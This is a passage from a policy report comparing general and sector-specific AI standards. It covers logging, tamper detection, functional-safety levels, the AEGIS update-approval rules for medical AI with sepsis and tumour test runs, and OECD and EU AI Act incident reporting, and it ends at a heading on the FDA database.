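The European draft partly answers this by requiring providers of systems that could cause irreversible harm to ensure that logs last until the harm can be identified and attributed. This rule is sensible for harms that come to light by themselves, but the provider has to estimate the period in advance, and some harms never come to light. For example, applicants refused by a biased model may never learn that it was biased. The draft defines harm to include interference with a person's rights even if that person is unaware of it, so on a literal reading the provider might have to keep such a system's logs indefinitely.

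Data protection law, by contrast, generally lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as it needs them. Under Article 4a, for example, a bank that finds and corrects an ethnic bias must then delete the ethnicity data. An investigator who arrives later can't repeat the test and has to rely on the bank's account of it. Keeping the test's code and grouped results would help, but the investigator still couldn't check the underlying data.

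### What a common log is good for

Even so, each sector doesn't need to design its own log from scratch. Investigators everywhere ask many of the same questions, such as what the system received, which version was running, what it produced and what people did next. Bisconti and Galisai want logs to use set fields and controlled vocabularies so that software can read and compare them. Regulators and auditors could then use one set of tools for many kinds of system, which would matter most to small authorities that can't afford to build their own.

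Clock accuracy is a good example of a requirement worth sharing across sectors. Suppose the vendor's server records a sepsis alert at 03:10 and the ward's system records antibiotics at 03:05, so the alert seems to have come too late to matter. If the ward's clock is ten minutes slow, the nurse actually gave the drug at 03:15, after the alert. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require synchronised time for safety-relevant functions. The ISO/IEC draft is looser and calls for timestamps accurate enough for the type of event and the system's purpose.

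They would also require tamper detection. One common method stores with each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the one before it, so if anyone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. This works equally well for records about faces, patients and loans. But it protects only what the system recorded, so it doesn't help if the vendor chose not to log a low score.

A common log would probably help most with faults that pass from one company to another. If 20 hospitals use the same sepsis software and it starts missing more cases at one of them, logging the model version in the same way at all 20 would let the vendor check whether the software also got worse at the others after the same update. If it did, the update is the likely cause. If it got worse at only one hospital, the problem may be in that hospital's data, perhaps because its laboratory changed units. Wong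 and colleagues could count alerts across 24 hospitals in 2021 because all of them used one company's model. With several vendors, each with its own format, someone would first have to convert the logs to a common format.

ISO/IEC 24970 has no fixed schema, so two vendors can both follow it and still produce logs in incompatible formats. A stricter standard would be hard to apply across sectors. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a logging policy adequate for a shop's chatbot would not satisfy a forensic audit in law enforcement.

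A workable compromise might require a few fields in every log, such as the time, the model version, the source and an identifier that the deployer can match to its other records. Sector rules would then specify the outcome each log must be linked to, who links them, and how long both sets of records must be kept. Article 12 is already structured this way for biometric identification, with one general duty and a short list of extra fields, but that list doesn't include the outcome.

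## One evaluation method with different pass marks: functional safety and medical AI

Tests, unlike logs, need a pass mark, and a sensible one depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake are. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own pass mark. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards for all AI define how to test a system and that each sector decide how good the result has to be.

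For over 25 years, engineers have worked in roughly this way on the electronics that protect factories and control cars. *AEGIS*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to medical AI.

### Shared tests and sector limits

Bisconti and Galisai think a general standard can't contain useful thresholds because AI is usually one component of a larger system. For example, software that predicts equipment failure has little direct effect. The risk depends on how operators interpret the prediction, how maintenance schedules change, and whether false alarms lead people to ignore the warnings. They add that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

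Their general standards would therefore include "hooks", places where a sector profile can insert its own targets. A general robustness standard might define tests of how a system handles unfamiliar data and whether its confidence estimates are calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to have the disease. A profile for medical triage could then set a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly clears) alongside its minimum sensitivity, both for a stated range of disease prevalence. It could also require calibration to hold across demographic groups.

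The same model can be useful in one hospital and nearly useless in another because prevalence, meaning how common a condition is, differs between them. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of other patients (its specificity) at both hospitals. If 100 of 1,000 patients at the first hospital have sepsis, the model raises 170 alerts, of which 80 are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 patients at the second have it, the model raises 107 alerts, of which 8 are correct.

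General standards could also settle how to deal with chance, since this doesn't depend on the sector. The same AI model can give different outputs on the same input, and two laboratories may measure sensitivities of 64% and 66% for the same product, which would then fail a 65% pass mark in one laboratory and meet it in the other. Bisconti and Galisai would count a test as reproducible if the measured result stays stable, even if individual outputs vary, and would have laboratories report confidence intervals.

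The main benefit is that a laboratory could use the same tools for hospitals and railways. The drawback is that a company has to show it followed the general method and met the sector's targets, and officials have to understand both. When nobody yet knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

### Robustness under the AI Act

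The AI Act's robustness requirement shows how much detail a sector may have to add. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust, which roughly means that they keep working when conditions are not ideal, but it sets no metrics or limits. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that nobody can test for robustness without first answering two questions, "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?"

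What must stay stable depends on which errors matter. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children. Blocking some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through, so the filter's precision, the share of selected videos that are suitable, matters most. A shop looking for shoplifters may accept false alerts to catch most thieves, so it cares more about recall, also called sensitivity.

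The changes a system must withstand also depend on its use, its data and the type of model, according to Tamponi and colleagues. Deliberate attacks on the input are a serious concern for self-driving cars but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Software that reads hospital scans may have to keep working when the scanner or the radiation dose changes.

Their argument goes further than Bisconti and Galisai's examples. If they are right, a sector has to choose many of its tests and metrics as well as its pass marks, so sectors can share less. They still want general standards for common principles and terms, supplemented by sector standards and a repository where companies could propose new test methods. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission already foresees some sector specifications, but Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards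 were still mostly general.

### The functional safety precedent

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic control and protection systems working correctly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing its general standard on the subject, IEC 61508, in 1998. Companies in many industries can use it directly, and several industries have written their own versions.

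IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, which express how reliable a protective function has to be. A function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shut-off, has a limit on the chance that it fails when needed. A function in constant use has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, lists the upper limits:

| Level | Rarely used: chance of failure per use | In constant use: dangerous failures |
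|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million hours |

Suppose a chemical tank would overflow about once every ten years without an automatic shut-off, and the company will accept one overflow in 5,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in 500 times it is needed. That limit is stricter than SIL 1 requires and falls within the range for SIL 2.

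The 5,000-year figure is the real pass mark, and the company has to get it from somewhere else, such as a regulator or its own policy. The part of the standard on choosing a level, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers several methods, and the choice among them depends on the sector and the circumstances.

### How carmakers rate risk

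The car industry's version, ISO 26262, came out in 2011, 13 years after the first parts of IEC 61508. Under it, engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- **Severity**, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive)
- **Exposure**, meaning how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high)
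- **Controllability**, meaning how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C1 (simple) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

A table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. In the table Lohn reproduces, ratings that add up to 10 give ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. For example, some self-steering failures rate D, while losing both rear lights rates A.

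Controllability has a large effect on the result. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for NHTSA, found controllability in none of the other standards it compared. In one of the report's examples, a car leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on. The radar may stop detecting the car ahead, and the two cars could collide. Severity is S3 and exposure is E2. If drivers can easily brake, controllability is C1 at most, so the total is at most 6 and the hazard gets no ASIL.

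Van Eikema Hommes doubts the evidence that drivers would react in time, and notes that a final rating has to reflect the worst driving situation, which may not be this one. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so C3 would be a more natural rating for the same ramp. That would raise the total to 8, or ASIL B, with no change in the radar. Two teams of engineers can therefore follow the same procedure for the same fault and arrive at different requirements.

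### What carried over

Much of the method carried over between industries. Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder (2021), in *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems*, drew on earlier comparisons of safety standards for aircraft, cars, railways, nuclear plants, medical devices, spacecraft and general industry. In all of these fields, engineers analyse hazards, derive safety requirements, assign levels of criticality, check the product against the requirements, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

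Zeller and colleagues turned these common elements into an eight-step process, and more than half of the steps are the same in every field. The fields differ in how they define the levels, pass requirements down to individual parts, and verify software, and in where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Zeller and colleagues had not yet tried the process in different industries, so this is evidence only that the written standards overlap.

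The machinery version of IEC 61508 kept its method and scale, whereas carmakers changed the scale. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide, shows the same hourly failure limits for SIL 1 to 3 as the general standard and leaves out SIL 4.

### Why the levels don't convert

ISO 26262 contains no conversion from ASILs to SILs, although both come with failure rates. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the limits for random hardware faults as 10 per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 per billion hours for both C and B. Lohn's table matches ASIL D to SIL 4, which has the same upper limit, but commercial guides often pair ASIL D with SIL 3. A failure rate alone doesn't determine the ASIL either, because B and C have the same limit.

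The two scales measure different things. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that IEC 61508 keeps the reliability of a protective function separate from the amount of risk it removes, while ISO 26262 combines the two when engineers determine an ASIL. *Review and Assessment of the ISO 26262 Draft Road Vehicle* (2012) considers it a strength of ISO 26262 that carmakers can judge a hazard without first knowing how often the components fail.

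The same failure rate can have very different consequences. A function that fails dangerously once in 100 million hours would fail about once in 11,400 years in a single factory that runs day and night. Across a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, it would fail four times a year. A regulator who copied the factory's limit into a rule for cars would be accepting many more accidents, possibly without noticing.

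### Applying the precedent to AI

Functional safety handles worn-out hardware better than it handles software. A relay fails at random, and tests on many relays show how often. Software usually fails the same way whenever the same conditions occur, and every copy has the same fault, so safety standards set no failure-rate targets for it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes targets for AI components anyway, some of which would be far less demanding than those in IEC 61508.

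Lohn calculates that if a camera system reads ten images a second and every misread image counts as a failure, it can misread at most one image in 36 million to meet the weakest numerical limit in aviation, one failure in 1,000 hours. That assumption is harsh, since a car sees the same pedestrian in many images and may also have radar. Lohn also notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Still, someone has to decide how many misread images in a row count as a failure, and the answer would differ between a car and a hospital scanner.

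The car standard also doesn't address some harms. Van Eikema Hommes notes that ISO 26262 defines a hazard as the result of a malfunction, meaning a departure from the design intent, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. A sepsis model that loses accuracy because the patients have changed is also still working as designed. A later car standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards without a malfunction, but *Risk Management Core* finds that it mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for judging how serious they are. The ISO 26262 severity scale measures injuries, so a loan refused because of an applicant's ethnicity would have no rating.

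So the precedent supports sharing a method among fields where the harm is physical and people can define failure. It offers an analogy for discrimination and gradual loss of accuracy, but little direct evidence.

### How AEGIS makes decisions

*AEGIS* addresses gradual loss of accuracy in medical AI that manufacturers retrain after sale. Its designers wanted written rules for these systems, partly because the US database of medical device problems can't capture this decline. One of its three modules takes in new patient data and retrains the model, another measures performance and drift, and the third applies the decision rules.

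The rules answer two separate questions: whether a newly trained version may replace the current one, and whether the version already in use is still safe. For a new version of the sepsis model, the rules run in this order and stop at the first that applies:

1. Reject the version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review, where people examine it, if sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or if sensitivity has dropped more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
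3. Approve it conditionally, with extra monitoring, if the drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70 or other measures, such as fairness, raise concern.
4. Otherwise approve it.

A separate alarm covers the version in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest patients falls below 0.65 or clearly below its earlier result, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The drift score is the share of 34 patient measurements, such as temperature and heart rate, whose distribution has changed according to a statistical test.

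The designers took the minimum of 0.65 from published reviews of the early warning scores that hospitals already use, reasoning that an AI model should do no worse. A sector profile would supply this kind of knowledge, which the designers could not have derived from the three modules.

### The sepsis run

The researchers used open data on intensive-care patients, over 20,000 of them from Hospital A. They set aside a fifth for testing every version and trained the first model on two fifths. Then they simulated ten updates. The first five used ordinary patients from the same hospital, and the researchers designed the rest to trigger particular decisions.

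| Version | New data | Drift score | Sensitivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first model) | 0.000 | 0.723 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Hospital A | 0.000 | 0.742–0.753 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from Hospital B | 0.412 | 0.809 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Hospital A | 0.000 | 0.702 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with heavily distorted values | 1.000 | 0.697 | Approve, with alarm |
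| 9 | Hospital A | 0.029 | 0.824 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted values and diagnoses | 1.000 | 0.428 | Reject, with alarm |

Version 6 caught more sepsis than any earlier version, but it also raised more false alarms. It would have passed a check on sensitivity alone, which doesn't count false alarms. Many of the new patients came from a different hospital, so the drift score led to extra monitoring.

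Version 7 was well above the floor, but its sensitivity of 0.702 was 0.021 below the reference of 0.723, or about two more missed cases for every 100 patients with sepsis. The tolerance was 0.015, so the rules required clinical review. The decision was close. Only 59% of 1,000 resamples of the test patients gave the same result, and the version would have passed with a tolerance of 0.03.

The rules approved version 8 even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, lower even than version 7's. The paper attributes this to a "gold-standard deferral" linked to the alarm, and without the alarm channel version 8 would have gone to clinical review too. There may be a good reason to quickly replace a failing model with one slightly worse than the reference, but a hospital would want to know about such an exception and couldn't learn of it from the four rules above.

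The researchers trained the last version on data in which they had reversed 80% of the positive diagnoses and 30% of the negative ones, and it caught 43% of cases. It clearly failed under the rules. The alarm also went off for the version in use, which did badly on the same corrupted data. In that situation, the hospital has no safe new version and has reason to doubt the old one.

No fairness limit was breached, so fairness measures never changed a decision. The researchers call the differences between groups small, but the gap in sensitivity between age groups or between the sexes reached 0.12, nearly six times the overall drop that sent version 7 to clinical review. Another hospital could reasonably set a stricter limit, and the same software would then produce a different decision on the same model.

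### The brain tumour run

The researchers also applied AEGIS to software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. They measured the overlap between the software's outline and the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on all 1,150 available scans scored 0.726, and they set the minimum acceptable score 0.05 lower, at 0.676.

Besides changing the limits, they switched off conditional approval and clinical review, leaving only approval and rejection, because an error could affect surgery or radiotherapy. They compared each new version with the latest approved one and allowed no decline. To detect drift, they looked for a fall in performance on the newest scans instead of counting changed measurements.

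Versions 1 and 2 scored below the floor and were rejected under the rules. Versions 3 to 7 passed, two with an alarm, and version 7 scored highest at 0.742. By then the researchers had begun adding scans taken before surgery to a model that had learned from scans taken after treatment. The next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723, above the floor, but all were rejected for scoring below version 7.

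A tolerance of 0.019 would have approved all five, because each approval lowers the score that the next version has to match. Small losses could then have added up to 0.044. But the rejections may be partly due to chance, since the test set had only 200 patients and their scores varied widely. Choosing between these risks requires knowledge of brain surgery and of how a slightly worse outline affects a patient.

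The two runs shared a module structure, and both checked for safety failures first. They differed in metric, floor, reference, drift measure and available decisions. As an extra check, the researchers also ran the full set of four decisions on the tumour data, and it worked, so the two runs could have had more in common. Even so, they fit Tamponi and colleagues' account, in which the use determines the tests as well as the pass marks.

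### Drift detection in a second hospital

The most realistic test in the paper compared patients from two hospitals, with no artificial damage to the data. The researchers used a group of Hospital A patients as the reference. At each of six batch sizes, they then drew 100 batches of other Hospital A patients and 100 batches of Hospital B patients. A good drift score should stay low for Hospital A and rise for Hospital B. The researchers had chosen the threshold of 0.30 using only data from Hospital A.

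| Patients per batch | Average drift score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.396 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.538 | 100% |

No batch from Hospital A scored above the 0.30 threshold, so there were no false alarms. With 100 or more patients per batch, the score ranked Hospital B's batches above Hospital A's essentially every time. But at 100 patients, none of Hospital B's batches crossed the threshold, and detection became reliable only at about 500.

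The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row. The score rises with the number of patients because a statistical test needs enough of them to be confident that a measurement has changed. A threshold of 0.30 is therefore a different standard for a large hospital than for a small one. A busy hospital might collect data on 500 patients in a few weeks, while a small unit could run for a year with a changed population before its score reached that threshold. The researchers suggest a minimum batch size, a lower threshold for small batches, or adding up evidence across batches. A profile that prescribed a drift score of 0.30 for all hospitals without such an adjustment would be a poor one.

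None of Hospital B's batches reached 0.90 either. Moving the model to a different hospital would therefore not have triggered the drift alarm, although a fall in the model's accuracy still could have.

### What the evidence covers

The researchers describe AEGIS as a proof of concept. They designed the data for versions 6 to 10 of the sepsis model to trigger particular decisions, so that part of the run confirms only that the rules work as written. It provides little evidence of how often such problems occur or whether the rules would catch unplanned ones. The researchers call every threshold illustrative and say that real ones need a formal hazard analysis.

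The model also had an easier task than it would in a hospital, because it used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, which can include readings taken after sepsis had begun. No hospital has yet used AEGIS with live patients.

The drift score detects only changes in the inputs, known as covariate shift. Suppose doctors start giving antibiotics earlier, so that patients with the same temperature and heart rate now develop sepsis less often. The measurements might not change, and the score would then stay near zero. Only the accuracy checks, which need the diagnoses, could detect the change.

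Both uses were medical, so the results don't show that the scheme would work for transport or credit. The scheme needs test cases with known answers, and a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A recorded traffic scene may have several acceptable answers. Once the car chooses one, the other drivers react and the rest of the recording no longer applies.

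## The OECD and EU forms for reporting AI incidents

Organisations mostly keep their logs and test results to themselves, but an incident report goes to someone outside, who may be able to spot the same fault in several places. If people in every sector described harm in the same terms, one authority could compare reports about cars, hospitals and banks.

Two general forms exist for reporting AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, published a voluntary one in early 2025. The European Commission has drafted another for the reports that the AI Act will require.

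### How the OECD chose its fields

The OECD started from four sources when it built its reporting form, according to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). These were its scheme for classifying AI systems; its portal for product recalls; its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which gathers incidents from the news; and the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate organisation.

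The OECD drew 88 possible fields from four sources. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them and added 19 to cover details those ten missed.

| Subject | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as title and date | 14 | 9 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 |
| People affected and rights | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
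| Other information | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 29 |

The technical fields on data and the model were cut the most, from 25 to four. This makes sense for a form anyone can fill in, since a patient or a passer-by won't know about the training data. But the fields were chosen because existing collections share them, so the form also has the gaps in those collections. None of the four sources is a specialist regulator's system for reporting accidents, and none of the 29 fields records how much people used the AI system.

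Only seven fields are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material, such as documents or links
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm, for example physical, economic or to fundamental rights.

The date, the country, the industry, and the system's name and version are optional. Most people would mention some of these in the description, and software can now extract them from free text, but only if the submitter included them.

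Four optional fields describe the sector: the industry (from an international standard list), the business function, any link to critical infrastructure, and how widely the system is used, from a pilot project to several countries. Choosing health care as the industry doesn't add any medical questions to the form.

The optional fields about harm include the number of deaths, injuries or people affected, the financial loss, and the groups who suffered, such as children or workers. Those about the system include its task and how far it acts without a human. Perset and colleagues intend the form to complement national reporting rules and suggest that others who adapt it could make more fields mandatory.

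### What Article 73 requires

*Article 73* of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
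- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. Fixed deadlines also apply, starting from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
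|---|---|
| Most cases | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", which harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |

A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

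Two exceptions narrow this duty. For medical devices, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to providers of Annex III systems, such as those used for credit scoring, if another EU law already gives them equivalent reporting duties. The exceptions are meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice.

### The Commission's draft guidance

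The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September, nearly eight weeks late, and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a final version.

The start date for the reporting duty has also become confusing. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments kept the Act's general start date. However, the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments postponed the rules that define them. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore lists the duty under the postponed dates, the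 first of which is in December 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets several vague terms. A malfunction includes a system's failure to reach the performance stated in its provider's technical documentation. An incident counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Serious harm to health includes a longer stay in hospital.

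The Commission reads the fundamental rights category narrowly. Only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale" would be reportable, so that authorities aren't overwhelmed by minor cases. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity and a credit system that excludes people with names from a certain region. It doesn't give a number for "large scale".

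The draft is unfinished. The space for an example of the medical device rule contains only an ellipsis, and the Commission promises to explain later how the Act fits with several sector-specific reporting laws.

The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is longer and more technical than the OECD's. It has fields for the date, the software version, the provider's analysis of the cause and any other authority that already has a report. It has no field for the sector, though an official could usually work that out from the system's stated purpose.

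The form has no exposure data either. The nearest field is the "estimated number of users affected", but the people harmed are often not the users. When a nurse uses sepsis software or a bank employee uses a credit model, the patient or the loan applicant bears the consequences.

### Three harms on the OECD form

Three invented cases show what can be reported in the seven mandatory fields. In the first, a driverless taxi hits a man on a crossing. In the second, software gives a patient a low risk score and doctors diagnose sepsis 14 hours later. In the third, a bank's credit model refuses 30% of applicants from an ethnic minority (600 of 2,000) and 18% of other applicants (1,440 of 8,000) over a year.

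| Field | Driverless taxi | Missed sepsis | Loan refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Driverless taxi hits pedestrian | Software misses sepsis | Model refuses more minority applicants |
| Description | Taxi with no driver hit a man on a crossing and broke his leg | Patient with a low score got antibiotics late and spent nine extra days in hospital | 30% of minority applicants refused, against 18% of others |
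| Relation to AI | Direct cause | Failure to act | Direct cause; failure to comply with legal frameworks |
| Submitter | Passenger | Ward doctor | Consumer group |
| Supporting material | Phone video | Summary of patient's chart | Table of refusals |
| Severity | Serious incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Harm type | Physical | Physical | Economic; fundamental rights |

All three fit, partly because the OECD defines an incident broadly enough to include a series of events. But the entries under "relation to AI" depend on who fills in the form. The OECD defines a direct cause as a malfunction or erroneous output that is the main reason for the incident. The taxi company might choose "other" instead, arguing that the man stepped out too late for any car to stop. Waymo took a similar position about the Santa Monica collision.

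A specialist would need more information in every case. A crash investigator would want to know the taxi's speed, when it detected the man and when it braked. A bank examiner would want to know which variables the loan model used, as well as both groups' incomes and credit histories, which could explain some or all of the gap.

In the sepsis case, the main problem is that a specialist can learn very little from a single report. Every useful warning system misses some patients, so the specialist needs to know what share it misses. Suppose one hospital treats 100 patients with sepsis and its software misses 15, while a smaller hospital treats 20 and its software misses 10. If doctors report every miss, the first hospital files more reports, although the second hospital's software is far worse. The OECD form has room for the number of people harmed but not for the number of patients with sepsis.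 The field on how widely a system is used wouldn't help, because both hospitals would choose the same option.

### The same harms under Article 73

Now suppose that all three cases happen in the EU after the new rules take effect.

The taxi case meets the definition because a broken leg that needs hospital treatment is serious harm to health. But Article 73 does not cover motor vehicles, which are among the products that follow their own sector's law, so the company would not have to report the incident to the AI authority.

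The **missed sepsis** also meets the definition if earlier treatment would probably have prevented the longer stay. The draft guidance gives a similar example, in which an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and a doctor misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to find. But the software is a medical device, so the provider reports the case under medical device law. The AI Act would require a report only if the fault also breached fundamental rights, for instance if the software missed sepsis much more often in one ethnic group, which this patient's chart alone could not show.

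Article 73 probably does apply to the loans. The Commission treats banks as already having equivalent duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers major computer failures, so under Article 73 they report only breaches of fundamental rights. One example in the draft guidance, a model that uses postcodes and so rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods, closely matches the invented case. The bank would have 15 days to report, or two if it used the model in enough EU countries for the breach to count as widespread.

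Of the three cases, only the bank's must be reported to the AI authority, and it is the one without a single event to report. The taxi company knows about its collision within minutes, but the bank's time limit starts when somebody becomes aware of the pattern, which requires comparing refusal rates. A bank that never compared them might never report. A bank that built its own model can't ignore the question, because providers must monitor their systems after sale, but the Act doesn't require a bank that bought its model to check for bias.

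Another kind of failure could fall outside both laws. Suppose an update makes the model much less accurate, and it wrongly refuses thousands of people, equally across all groups. This may not be a major failure under DORA, because the computers are running normally, and it may not be a breach of fundamental rights, because the errors don't single anyone out.

### What public databases contain

AIM and the AI Incident Database already collect incidents without waiting for official reports. AIM finds them in well-known news outlets. People submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review each one.

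Nobody knows what share of all incidents either collection contains, because there is no independent count of the total. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the lack of a standard way to track the effects of AI in use is a basic obstacle to regulating it. Reliance on the news probably favours visible harms. Axios covered the Santa Monica collision within days, whereas Earnest's lending model became widely known through a legal settlement. A single late diagnosis of sepsis would rarely make the news.

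The number of entries isn't a good measure of harm either, because one entry can cover far more harm than another. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1,375 by mid-2026. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the entries behind ten well-known cases. A cluster of Russian influence operations takes up four entries, while a single entry covers sexualised images that people made with the Grok chatbot without the subjects' consent, at up to about 6,700 an hour. Another single entry covers psychological harm to chatbot users, although OpenAI estimated that some 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

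Paeth and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 entries in the AI Incident Database and found such aggregate harms persistently hard to index. The entry counts do not show that influence operations are four times as serious as the chatbot problem.

The collections also describe incidents differently. The AI Incident Database uses two classification schemes, one with 70 criteria from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and another with 18. AIM uses 27 criteria, and Perset and colleagues note that its severity scale, which includes hazard, injury and death, relates mostly to physical harm. The scale suits the taxi and sepsis cases but has no obvious category for a refused loan.

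### Proposals for a common core

Most proposals for mandatory reporting start from a set of fields that every sector would share. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, CSET, 2025) proposes fields for the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The OECD, by contrast, makes even the system's name optional. A mandatory scheme can reasonably include technical data among the shared fields because it can demand the data from the company that has them.

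Gailmard and colleagues focus on the rules around the form. They say a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports, how quickly, who receives the information, and what penalties or protections apply. They recommend mandatory reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because broad reporting requirements could produce a large volume of poor data.

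This would work well for the taxi but badly for the loans, because each refusal looks minor and the applicants don't know how the bank treated anyone else. Unless the designers listed discrimination by name among the severe events, reports would depend on people who can't see the problem.

Gomez and colleagues ask when an incident in one country should lead to an international response. They reduced 27 candidate criteria to eight, which an official would work through in order:

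1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does any exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Is it one of a few dangers that need immediate action, such as help with making biological weapons?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
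7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

In a test on the ten cases, these criteria led to an international response for five, an alert for two and no action for three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part. Criterion 4 mattered most for the Grok images, since each image on its own would have scored too low.

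The test was small, and the researchers chose the cases and did the scoring themselves. One result also looks questionable, because they report that both the Grok images and the psychological harm met the severity requirement of level 4 out of 5, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. They seem to have relied on their overall judgement of several level 3 harms, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

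Gomez and colleagues left out the affected sector because they think equally severe incidents deserve the same response, whatever the sector. That is sensible for deciding whether to call other governments. But someone first has to notice the harm and judge its severity, which takes sector knowledge in medicine or lending.

### Reporting a rate instead of an event

Gomez and colleagues also point to a deeper problem, which affects their own criteria as much as the AI Act. Some harms are "standing conditions", which continue at a low level across many people and have no clear beginning or end. Requiring a report for any such harm would make reporting constant, while exempting them all would leave them unreported.

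One proposal is to borrow a method from finance, where banks track fraud losses and escalate them when they exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how common or how severe a harm is. This would require agreed categories of harm, continuous monitoring and enough data to establish what is normal.

This fits sepsis well. In the earlier logging example, the hospital could report that the share of cases caught fell from 70% to 50%, even if no single missed case stood out.

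It fits the loans less well, because if the bank's model has treated minority applicants worse since its first day, the rate never changes and the trigger never fires. A fixed limit, which Gomez and colleagues also allow for, could catch this, but the result depends on what the limit measures. In the invented case, the bank refuses minority applicants about 67% more often than others. But it approves 70% of minority applicants and 82% of others, a ratio of 85%, so it would pass the 80% rule of thumb that US agencies use for hiring.

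## The FDA's adverse event database and AI medical devices

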